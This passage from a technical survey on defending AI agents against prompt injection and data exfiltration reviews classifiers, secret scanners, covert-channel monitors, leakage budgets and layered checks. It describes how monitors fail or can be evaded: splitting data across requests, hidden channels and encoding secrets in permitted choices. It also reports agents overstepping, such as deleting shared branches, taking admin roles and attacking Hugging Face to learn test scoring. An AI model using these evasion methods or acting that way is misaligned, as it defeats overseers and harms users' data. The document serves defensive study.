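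When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another approach. This makes false alarms less disruptive but gives a compromised agent more chances to send data out. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three succeeded would be about 16%. Real attempts would probably resemble one another, so the true figure could be quite different.

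Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later improvement from giving the classifier more context. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, the developers gave it facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Together with new rules on handling data, this reduced the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. An email assistant's harness could similarly look up the manager's address in a contact list that outsiders cannot edit and give the result to the judge, which would then have the missing fact without reading anyone's email.

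In a separate study, Anthropic swapped one approval request in a coding session for a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the result casts doubt on TokenWall's practice of not counting referred attacks as successes. If owners approved the 29 attacks referred to them as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, about 25 more attacks would succeed, raising the attack success rate from 12.5% to about 41%.

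*Auto-review* describes a similar checker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A separate agent reviews Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. In internal use, OpenAI found that this reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests and that 99.93% of all actions could proceed, which implies that only about 8% of actions reached the reviewer. The reviewer therefore rarely interrupts people, but its approval rate does not measure how many of the approved actions were harmful.

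Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so the test provides very little evidence of what auto mode's classifier contributed. With full access, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, though the sandbox may account for part of the drop with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

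### Why vague requests limit every check

Even a better judge model could not tell from "deal with my inbox" whether the user wants the assistant to answer a client's question. Suppose 100 users make this request, and each has the same email from a client asking for the new delivery date. Seventy would be happy for the assistant to give the date, and thirty would not. If the judge receives the same request and the same call each time, it has no basis for treating these users differently. It makes 30 mistakes if it always allows the reply and 70 if it always blocks it. Reading the client's email more closely would not help, because the email does not show what each user wants.

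Each design handles this uncertainty differently. Task Shield's scoring would pass almost any reply, because almost any reply contributes something to dealing with an inbox. When in doubt, AlignmentCheck allows the action. Auto mode's rules treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" of a code project. Claude prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

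Even under a strict rule, the judge must recognise what counts as approval. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted as approval a statement that did not cover the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

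Some requests ask the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Jia and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list containing specific jobs, such as paying an electricity bill. Task Shield allows for requests like this. But if a stranger can add an item to the list, the judge has to decide whether the user meant to authorise that item too. The "compliance validation" email used against ChatGPT exploited the same uncertainty.

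Delegating work to another agent can hide how vague the original request was. If the main agent turns "deal with my inbox" into an instruction for a sub-agent to send the client the new date, the instruction looks like a specific request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's original words.

The remaining options are for the assistant to get more information or to do less without it. A standing rule against discussing dates with clients would settle the example. Without such a rule, the assistant could sort the mailbox and draft the reply, then ask the user to approve the recipient and the new date before sending anything. This check is useful only if the user reads the request, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Users are more likely to consider a request carefully if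 the assistant asks only about consequential messages.

### Harmful actions with no planted text

An intent check can catch harmful actions even when no attacker is involved. In one case from Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked both actions. A rule that checks only for untrusted text could have allowed them, because Claude was trying to complete a genuine request, though by unacceptable means.

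The same comparison applies when an agent pursues something nobody asked for. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a July cybersecurity test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The scripts that would have added a blind-copy recipient to outgoing mail also had no connection to the health document the user wanted. A judge that sees such a script before it runs can detect the mismatch without explaining the agent's motive.

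Actions that mostly fit the request are harder to judge. The Korean reporter had asked for research papers, so calling a search service was appropriate, but including the reporter's email address was not. A judge that checks only whether the search serves the request would approve the call. The check has to cover each argument and how much data it discloses. Even then, it will miss a secret hidden in the text unless the monitor also inspects the content.

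## Finding secrets and hidden data in outbound messages

An email can go to the right manager and contain the summary the user asked for, but also include a working password. Many systems therefore inspect a message and its destination just before it goes out. Like confidentiality labels, these checks apply regardless of why the agent included the password. The table shows how four common checks would apply to the Project X assistant.

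| Check | What it stops | What still gets through | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known secrets | A stored password, or text in the format of an access key | A secret in an unfamiliar format, or one the agent has rewritten | A harmless reference number that looks like a key |
| List of allowed destinations | An email to the stranger's address | Anything sent to a permitted address | The first email to a new client |
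| Limit on volume | An export of the whole mailbox | A single password | A large attachment |
| Link check | A web address built from private data | A choice among approved addresses | Private or very new pages |

### Matching known secrets

If the harness holds the user's passwords, it can search each message for those exact strings. To find other secrets, scanners use regular expressions, patterns that describe the format of a type of credential. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, tested such patterns by generating credentials that fit them and changing the surrounding text. One scanner with 43 rules detected at least 99.76% of credentials in each of ten kinds of surrounding text, but only 52.33% when the credential ended in a hyphen. In the hyphen case, two rules failed every time and three matched only part of the credential, so a monitor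 that deleted only the matched part would still send the rest.

Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault: it accepted only certain characters after a credential, which affected six of the nine credential types it could detect. The faults matter less often in practice than these figures suggest, because one common type of token never triggers the hyphen problem and another triggers it once in 64 cases. Mishra, who wrote the 43-rule scanner, found no significant difference in overall detection between the three scanners tested.

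Loosening the patterns leads to false alarms. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports that one scanner, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms in tests on production web applications. Another, Titus, was right in 78.4% of its alarms but found only 20.6% of the credentials. Web code is full of random-looking identifiers, so a scanner would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary email.

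### Allowed destinations and volume limits

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running a small Qwen model to summarise web pages. The pages contained planted instructions to send private data from the agent's context to an attacker's server. Requests reached the server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks the agent's final answer looked harmless.

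The team then tested several defences, with 30 runs each. A list of allowed domains blocked every request, but 66.7% of attacks still succeeded when the agent's instructions included a warning. This was an easy test for the list because the attacker's domain was clearly not on it. Lan and colleagues point out that real attackers can go through a compromised legitimate site, or through a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere.

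Their results for content filters are less convincing. One filter blocked random-looking values in web addresses, using Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the text that each character makes up, and the filter blocked values above 4.0. No data reached the attacker with this filter on, but we can learn little from this about how well the filter works, because the agent never tried to send any. It had tried in every run without a defence, and a filter that acts after the model requests a call should not change whether the model requests it. The paper's example key also scores only about 3.85, so the filter would have let it through.

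Volume limits restrict how much data an agent can send to a permitted destination. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model with a hidden backdoor that leaks data in searches that look relevant, which existing guardrails failed to stop. The paper recommends combining allowed destinations with per-tool quotas on data volume and the randomness of URL parameters.

A monitor has to apply such quotas across requests. When Lan and colleagues had the agent split the data among several requests, the share of runs with detectable sensitive data in the first request fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. At least one request still reached the attacker in about 77% of runs. The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper reports a lower leak rate for the first three requests than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own definition. Even so, a check that recognises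 only complete keys can miss a key that is split across requests.

### How OpenAI checks links

Opening a link sends the full web address to the site's owner, so an address can leak private data even if the agent never writes a message. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites was not enough. Besides the problem of redirects, a strict list produces too many warnings. OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public:

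1. An independent crawler records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent wants to load an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in this index.
3. If there is a match, the agent loads the page.
4. If there is none, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may include information from the conversation.

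An address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain this user's data. The Project X assistant could open a public news article without asking, but a colleague's link to a private document would trigger a warning even if the link were harmless. OpenAI uses the same mechanism, Safe Url, for navigation in its Atlas browser and for searches in Deep Research. In some cases it shows the user the information the agent would send and asks for confirmation.

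The guarantee covers only data leaked through the address itself. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an attacker can still learn something from which of several indexed pages the agent opens. The blogger, who reported the original weakness to OpenAI in 2023, suggests storing pages for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits within a session. Either would reduce this leak but not stop it. The blogger also found that OpenAI had left an earlier version of the check out of its macOS and iOS apps.

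### The Agentic Immune System

Text filters can miss a credential that the model has encoded, or split across many replies. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) presents the Agentic Immune System, a research prototype with three detectors designed to catch these cases. Chauhan and Revankar tested its parts on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

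**Activations before output.** CIFT reads the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute, just before it writes a reply. For each of the later layers, it measures how far these numbers are from those for 500 harmless prompts:

*d* = √ Σ (*z*ⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + λ)

In this formula, *z*ⱼ is one activation, μⱼ and σⱼ² are its mean and variance on harmless prompts, and λ is a small constant. A small neural network turns the distances into an alarm. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random attack prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 99.8% of the time, and CIFT wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. Encoding the output didn't help the attacker, because CIFT measures activations before the model produces any output. But this was a controlled test in which the researchers knew where the credentials were, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

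*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports weaker results from a harder test, in which one agent pressed another for a secret over as many as 20 rounds. On Qwen3-32B, an activation detector caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. A simple classifier that counted words in the conversation ranked calls almost as well, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.98 for the activation detector. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on labelled examples.

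False alarms also add up over a run. At a 5% rate per call, if the alarms are independent, 64% of harmless 20-call runs will have at least one. Raghav found that stopping at any alarm would end most harmless runs. The detector also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it can't replace a check on who may receive the data.

**Planted credentials.** DP-HONEY places fake credentials in the model's context and searches its output for them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send one, so a match is strong evidence of a leak. To make the fakes realistic, DP-HONEY generates them from counts of which characters follow one another in real credentials. It adds random noise to the counts so that no single real credential has much effect on the fakes, but this doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't tell the fakes from real credentials.

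Suppose the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who cannot distinguish them takes one at random. If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability β, the chance of detection is

P(detect) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β).

With one real credential, four fakes and a 1% miss rate, the chance of an alarm is about 79%. Otherwise, the attacker usually gets the real credential undetected. If something in the context identifies the real one, such as a note that it opens the client database, the fakes offer almost no protection. It's safer to keep real credentials in the software that runs the tools. The model can then leak only fakes, and the formula gives 99%.

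**Leakage over several turns.** NIMBUS estimates how many bits of the secret each reply reveals and adds up the estimates. A trained model compares the reply with the true secret and 16 alternatives, so the score for one turn cannot exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. With the 10-bit budget used in the tests, NIMBUS removes suspicious text once the total reaches 9 bits and blocks the reply at 10. An attack that finishes in two turns can score at most about 8.2 bits, so NIMBUS neither removes text nor blocks a reply.

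NIMBUS detected 45 attacks in 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, while LlamaGuard, a filter that checks each turn separately, detected six. NIMBUS blocked nothing by mistake, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often a long, harmless conversation would use up the budget. The attacks it missed leaked data early and ended before the total was high enough for detection. Chauhan and Revankar warn that the score can underestimate the true leakage.

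The table shows how the detectors performed on single-turn attacks from four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Detectors switched on | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for planted credentials | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Planted credentials and leakage score | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Activations | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
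| All three | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The conference abstract of *Caught in the Act(ivation)* makes stronger claims than the full paper. It reports a false-alarm rate of 0.5% across 2,439 attack attempts and describes the system as better than every alternative. The full paper used a smaller set of attacks and makes no such claim. Its combined system raises an alarm whenever any detector does, so with the same settings its false-alarm rate can't be lower than the activation detector's 1.5%.

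CIFT, the activation detector, reads the end of the prompt, although the abstract describes it as reading the positions of the credentials themselves. The full paper explains that reading those positions would fail because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a credential near the start has the same activations whatever an attacker writes later.

For the Project X assistant, the most serious gap is that the prototype doesn't inspect tool-call arguments, such as the email body passed to `send_email`. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the credential search and the leakage score to these arguments before the harness runs the call. They also note that starting a new session resets the leakage total unless the harness saves it.

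### Extra information in an ordinary message

A message can also carry information that its visible content does not reveal. For example, two people can agree on a code that uses the spacing of a sentence or the choice between two synonyms to convey information. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for such hidden channels. The monitor is meant to work even if an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send.

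The best hiding methods are undetectable in principle, so the monitor doesn't rely on recognising them. Instead, it rewrites each message so that different versions of the same content come out alike:

1. It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts structured data in a fixed order.
2. It blocks recognisable credentials and estimates how much information any random-looking text could hold.
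3. It standardises spacing, punctuation, synonyms and some sentence forms. A language model can rephrase the whole message instead.
4. It limits how much and how often the agent sends, and it can release messages at fixed intervals so that their timing reveals nothing.

If an agent could write the same summary in eight ways and the monitor converts all eight to the same wording, the recipient learns nothing from the agent's choice. For images, the monitor reduces each colour channel to 64 levels. For audio, it removes sounds that people cannot hear. It leaves images and audio unchanged if they have a valid signature from an approved program.

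To measure what remains, Metere hid random bits in messages and tried to recover them after the monitor had processed the messages. The residual capacity is the mutual information between a hidden bit *X* and the recovered bit *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

A receiver who always recovers the bit gets 1 bit of information per hidden bit, one who can only guess gets 0, and one who is right 90% of the time gets about 0.53.

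With every stage enforcing its rules, the measured capacity was zero for 14 of the 15 hiding methods tested. The exception was the average brightness of an image, which the monitor can't fix at one value without ruining the image. The monitor instead rounds brightness to one of *B* levels, which leaves up to log₂ *B* bits per image, or 3 bits with the default of eight levels.

The default settings are much weaker, removing an average of 60.2% of the capacity to hide data in text. They did nothing to limit four of the nine listed methods of hiding data in a message's content, though the monitor logged every attempt. Metere chose these settings to avoid changing legitimate messages when a company first installs the monitor. Even the default settings may damage text in some languages, since ordinary Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters they remove.

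Full enforcement is riskier because standardising spaces can break a program whose meaning depends on indentation, and replacing a synonym can alter a contract. Fixed release times also delay messages. The paper reports that no colour value in the images changed by more than 2 out of 255, but it doesn't report how long messages wait or how many legitimate ones the monitor damages. Metere, who designed the tests, works for the company that makes the monitor. The tests used 20 trials for each text method and left out the rephrasing model, so the results of zero apply only to the methods tested.

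### Why a monitor needs a leakage budget

No monitor can reduce leakage to zero while the agent has choices. Even if a message has fixed wording, the agent can reveal one bit by sending it or not. More generally, a choice among *N* permitted messages can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, because *N* messages can distinguish at most *N* possibilities.

Suppose the assistant may offer a client any one of 16 meeting times. Each offer is harmless, but the choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A secret six-digit code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, so five offers could reveal it. A monitor that reads only the messages can't distinguish times chosen to encode the code from times chosen to fit the user's calendar. The monitor could allow only one time, but the assistant would be much less useful. It could also make the assistant choose before it has access to the code, so that the choice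 can't depend on it.

Otherwise, the monitor needs a cumulative budget as well as a check on each message. If the agent has *N*₁ options for the first message, *N*₂ for the second and so on, a cautious budget of *B* bits requires

log₂ *N*₁ + log₂ *N*₂ + … + log₂ *N*ₙ ≤ *B*.

This counts the most that the messages could reveal, so harmless messages use up the budget too. A monitor could instead estimate the actual leakage, as NIMBUS does, but an underestimate would let secrets out. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a related bound for attackers who question a model repeatedly. To reduce their error rate to ε, they need at least log(1/ε)/*I* queries, where *I* is the information each response reveals. Halving the leakage per response doubles this minimum, but the attacker can still succeed.

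Metere gives each destination a budget that refills over time, which limits the rate of leakage but not the total. At one bit an hour, a 128-bit key could leak in less than six days. The user can replace a key before it has fully leaked, but can't replace a medical diagnosis. If one attacker can read several destinations, their budgets also add up.

*PlanTwin* (2026) instead limits how much an agent may disclose about each object, such as a file, across all tasks. Average planning quality over 58 tasks fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. On coding tasks, however, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520, because the agent repeatedly needed objects whose disclosure limits had been reached in earlier tasks.

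When several agents work in sequence, each can have its own budget. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses these budgets to derive a limit on total leakage, but assumes that the agents' secrets are independent. That assumption would fail if two agents read different Project X emails about the same missed deadline.

A budget is also a poor defence against a large leak at the start. If the assistant puts a whole password in its first email, the check on that message has to catch it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examined 970 runs with several agents and found that 188 of 311 first-time disclosures (60.5%) came between the first and third turns. It found no evidence that disclosures kept accumulating afterwards.

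## Combining the layers

The Project X assistant could now have a source check, an intent check and a secret scanner, each with its own verdict on the same email. The harness has to turn these verdicts into one decision, and there are three common ways to do it:

- Veto: the harness blocks the call if any layer objects.
- Escalation: each layer allows the call, blocks it or declares it unclear, and only unclear calls go to the next layer.
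- Overruling: a later layer reviews the calls that earlier layers flagged, and its verdict is final.

### What each rule does to the error rates

Suppose three layers miss 20%, 10% and 30% of attacks, and wrongly flag 2%, 5% and 3% of harmless calls. Under a veto, an attack gets through only if all three layers miss it. If they fail independently, that happens in

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6% of attacks.

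But a harmless call now has to satisfy all three layers, so the harness blocks

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.097, or 9.7% of harmless calls.

If the third layer can overrule the first two, 31.4% of all attacks get through, because the first two together flag 98% of attacks but the third clears 30% of those. Wrongly blocked calls fall to about 0.2%, because two layers must now wrongly flag the same call.

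With escalation, the result depends on how often a layer wrongly allows or blocks a call instead of passing it on. Suppose the first layer blocks 75 of 100 attacks, allows five without further checks and passes 20 to a judge that misses 30% of them. The judge lets six more attacks through, for a total of 11. If the first layer also allows 950 of 1,000 harmless calls, blocks ten and passes on 40, and the judge wrongly blocks 3% of those 40, the harness blocks about 1.1% of harmless calls. The judge runs on only 40 of the harmless calls instead of all 1,000.

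| Rule | Attacks that get through | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| Escalation, with the extra assumptions above | 11% | 1.1% |
| Overruling by the third layer | 31.4% | 0.2% |

### Layers that fail on the same cases

The 0.6% figure assumes independence, which is hard to justify when an attacker chooses the cases. The share of attacks that all three layers miss can be as high as the lowest individual miss rate:

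P(all miss) ≤ min(0.20, 0.10, 0.30) = 0.10.

At that limit, 10% of attacks get through, about 17 times as many as if the layers failed independently. Overlap changes the false alarm rate much less. If the layers wrongly flag the same harmless calls, the combined rate falls only from 9.7% to 5%.

Layers fail together when they rely on the same fact. Suppose the mail client adds every sender to the contact list. The stranger's address then passes three checks because it counts as a trusted source for the recipient field, appears among the approved destinations, and is in the manager's contacts when the intent judge looks them up. Two judges that run on the same model and read the same email could also accept the same false claim.

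Another layer helps most when it draws on different evidence from the others. A kernel record of network connections, a contact list that outsiders cannot edit and the user's own words are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. To measure the combined miss rate, a developer has to run all the layers on the same attacks and count the attacks that every layer misses.

### How Agent-Sentry divides the work

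The latest version of *Agent-Sentry* describes a complete system built on escalation. The system checks only action tools, such as `send_email`, and lets the agent read freely.

The first layer is a structural classifier. It uses 17 measurements of how data moved through the run, such as the number of earlier reads, the share of arguments from untrusted sources, and whether a sensitive value appears in the user's request. It does not interpret the text. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, converts the measurements into a probability that the call is malicious. The harness allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and treats anything in between as unclear.

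An alternative version replaces XGBoost with eleven hand-written detectors. One warns when an address comes from a tool that never supplied addresses in harmless runs, and another checks whether every sensitive value appears in the user's request. The software then searches past runs for combinations of detector results that occurred only in harmless calls or only in attacks. If a new call matches no combination, the published rule allows it, which seems to conflict with the paper's claim that unfamiliar behaviour goes to the judge.

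The second layer is an allowlist of argument values from earlier harmless runs, such as recipients, account numbers and file names. It omits message bodies and web addresses because they change too often. This layer can allow a call or pass it on, but it never blocks one. According to the paper's formula, a call goes to the judge if a value is not on the list and the value's source is untrusted, is unknown or does not contain the value. In the paper's example, however, a call with a listed address still goes to the judge because the address came from an untrusted tool result. This difference matters for Project X because, under the formula, the stranger's email could direct the summary to any client the assistant had written to before.

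The third layer is a language model that checks intent. An earlier version received only trusted inputs: the user's request, the history of tool calls and the pending call. The latest version also receives the reported source of each argument and short excerpts from the untrusted results that supplied them. The model can now approve "pay the bill from bills.txt" after reading the bill, but an attacker may have written some of the text it reads.

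The judge checks whether a value came from ordinary content or from a passage that contains instructions. The paper acknowledges that a convincing fake invoice could pass this test. The stranger's plain claim that the manager has a new address could probably pass it too.

### What Agent-Sentry's results show

The team built a dataset of 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, of which 3,299 were harmless and 2,081 were successful attacks. A language model wrote 757 user tasks and 3,734 rewordings of them, to cover more ordinary behaviour than existing benchmarks do. The team kept all rewordings of a task in the same split, so the system was never tested on a rewording of a training task. A smaller set of 670 runs came from the original tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

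Each cell gives the share of harmless runs allowed, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

| Test | XGBoost version | Detector version |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset, held-out tasks | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Original tasks, fitted only on the new dataset | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Original tasks, held-out runs | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| Original tasks, fitted and tested on the same runs | Not reported | 95.1% / 94.3% |

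*Agent-Sentry* bases its claim to the best balance against its competitors on the last row, which shows how well the detectors classify runs they have already seen. The held-out rows are a better guide to deployment. In those rows, the XGBoost version blocks only 3.6% of harmless runs on the new dataset, but nearly a third on the original tasks. The original tasks often let a file or email supply every sensitive value, which looks much like an attack to a classifier trained on more specific requests. That set also has only 126 harmless runs, so the percentages are imprecise.

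On the new dataset, the XGBoost classifier settled 96.1% of decisions, the allowlist 0.8% and the judge 3.1%.

| Layers used, XGBoost version | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Time added per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.073 s |
| Classifier and allowlist | 93.7% | 96.3% | Under 0.01 s |
| Judge alone | 98.0% | 95.4% | 2.40 s |

The figures for the first two layers cover only the runs those layers could settle. The judge alone was about as accurate as the full system, allowing slightly more of both the harmless runs and the attacks. The clear benefit of the other layers was that they saved time.

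They may also make the system less fragile. With a simpler, untuned prompt, the same judge allowed only 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked only 75.5% of attacks. Sending the judge only 3.1% of decisions limits the damage from a bad prompt. This gives less protection against an attacker who can fool the judge, because that attacker would try to create calls unclear enough to reach it. In tests, the system blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of each of three styles of planted instruction, but none was designed to get past this monitor.

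A more basic weakness is that the system relies on the agent to report where each argument came from. *Agent-Sentry* checks these reports by searching for the value in the claimed source and in earlier untrusted results. If the agent claims that the user supplied the stranger's address, the search will find it in the stranger's email. But if the email spells the address out as "name at example dot com" and the agent converts it to the usual form, an exact search would find nothing, and the system would have to rely on the other detectors or on the agent's report. All three layers use the reported sources, so one false report can cause errors in all of them. The paper suggests using a separate model to track sources. A harness that recorded sources itself, or attributed them with a tool such as Sightline, would also reduce the dependence on the agent's reports.

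### A reviewer that can overrule NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues tested overruling by having a language model review NeuroTaint's flags. The model received only the 203 TaintBench scenarios, out of 400, that NeuroTaint had flagged, and classified each action by whether it was unsafe enough to block. It therefore could not recover the 13 flows that NeuroTaint had missed.

| Reviewer | Real flows still flagged | False alarms left | Recall | F1 |
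|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 16 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.922 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.945 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the only reviewer that improved F1 compared with using no reviewer. It removed every false alarm and discarded only eight real flows. GPT-4.1-mini, which also ran the agents, discarded 61, almost a third of the real flows.

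Even the best result is hard to interpret. TaintBench's labels record whether information flowed from the source to the sink, but the reviewer judged whether the action was unsafe, so correctly clearing a harmless flow counted as a miss. The instructions also made false alarms easier to recognise, because they told the reviewer to answer "safe" when a case merely shared a topic with the source, as 14 of the 16 false alarms did. The reviewer also received the scenario's identifier and "flow family". If the family names resembled those in the paper's results, such as "topical-overlap control", they would have revealed the answer.

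Overruling warnings suits an audit better than a live check, because wrongly overruling one in an audit leaves a finding out of the report, while doing so before a `send_email` call allows the message to be sent.

### Fixed rules and learned judgement

Security engineers disagree about how much a model should decide which actions to allow. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance that argues for fixed rules, written by specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say "The model is never the control" and want a policy engine to refuse every tool call that no rule permits. Such an engine works even when an attacker has taken over the model, and it always gives the same result for the same call.

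*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) provides some support for combining layers, using a system that learns normal sequences of tool calls. Restricting the sequence of calls removed most of an attacker's options, but attackers who substituted synonyms still got past loose limits on the calls' arguments 18% of the time. Exact lists of permitted values were needed as the final protection.

The best argument for learned judgement is that the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In an example from *Agent-Sentry*, some users ask the assistant to email Lily White, while another asks only to delete a calendar event and a planted instruction tells the assistant to email her. A fixed list of allowed recipients must either include her and allow the attack, or exclude her and block the legitimate emails. Progent, which applies fixed rules to tools and their arguments, blocked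 97.7% of attacks in the paper's new dataset but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs, and only 9.0% in the travel environment.

Progent did much better on the original benchmark tasks, where it allowed 93.7% of harmless runs and blocked 88.4% of attacks. Rules work well when a developer can list the legitimate cases in advance. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks with 31.0% utility. Comparing it with Agent-Sentry is less informative because CaMeL had to complete the tasks in live runs, while Agent-Sentry only had to allow recordings of runs that had already succeeded.

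For the email assistant, code should decide whether a message contains a stored password or goes to a banned address, because neither depends on what the user meant. No model should be able to reverse that decision. A model is better suited to judging whether a reply serves the request "deal with my inbox", since that depends on what the request means and can't be settled by a list of addresses. Fixed rules still need reliable inputs, because if the agent misreports the source of an address, a deterministic check will make the same mistake every time.

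### Why frequent approval requests fail

When layers disagree, asking the user to approve the flagged call lets them overrule the monitor, and people review poorly when they have to do it often. According to Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated classifier's rate stayed flat.

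A user who rejects 5% of attacks would approve 95 of every 100 that the other layers had caught and referred. Using the same person as an additional veto would do little harm, but it would only lower the 0.6% in the earlier example to 0.57%.

Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or time pressure rather than trust. A monitor that learns the user's preferences from past clicks could therefore get them wrong.

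Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some cases involved both). For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most deployed prompts show a raw command on a single line, while richer displays tend to be used for file edits and whole plans.

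People seem to consider plans more carefully than individual requests. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of requests. Some of those rejections are probably about quality, not safety, so the gap doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), harmless AgentDojo tasks needed an average of 0.75 approval prompts each, and simulated approvers let all 97 tasks finish. But when the researchers modelled fatigue, fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. They also warn against skipping approval on the strength of the agent's claim that a call came from a safe source. Agent-Sentry depends on the same kind of self-report.

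A better prompt for Project X would show the full address, the message, the attachments and the source that the harness recorded for the recipient. It should also show relevant earlier steps, since several permitted actions can add up to one the user would refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a display that links past actions to their combined consequence.

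Lasting permissions should be narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so the user could permit future Project X summaries to the manager without permitting every email. In its small trial, all 16 participants chose this design over a language model in cases where the two disagreed about whether to ask the user.

### An order for the email assistant

Under a pure veto, the order of the layers affects how much compute and time the checks take, but not the decision. The checks that use the least compute should therefore run first, because a block makes the later ones unnecessary. Under escalation, the order also affects security, since an early "allow" prevents any further check. A sensible compromise is to use escalation for actions the user can undo and a veto for the rest.

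Nobody has proved that one order is best for Project X, but the evidence favours this one:

1. Fixed limits, in milliseconds. The harness blocks stored passwords, banned destinations and oversized exports. Neither the judge nor a quick click from the user can reverse these blocks.
2. Sources and readers, also in milliseconds if the harness has recorded them. Every address, including blind copies, must come from the user's request or a protected contact list, and its owner must be allowed to read the content. A request that names the manager counts as permission for that summary.
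3. Intent, in a second or two. The judge checks every email, even if the earlier layers found nothing wrong, because nobody can take back a sent message. Saving a draft can skip this step.
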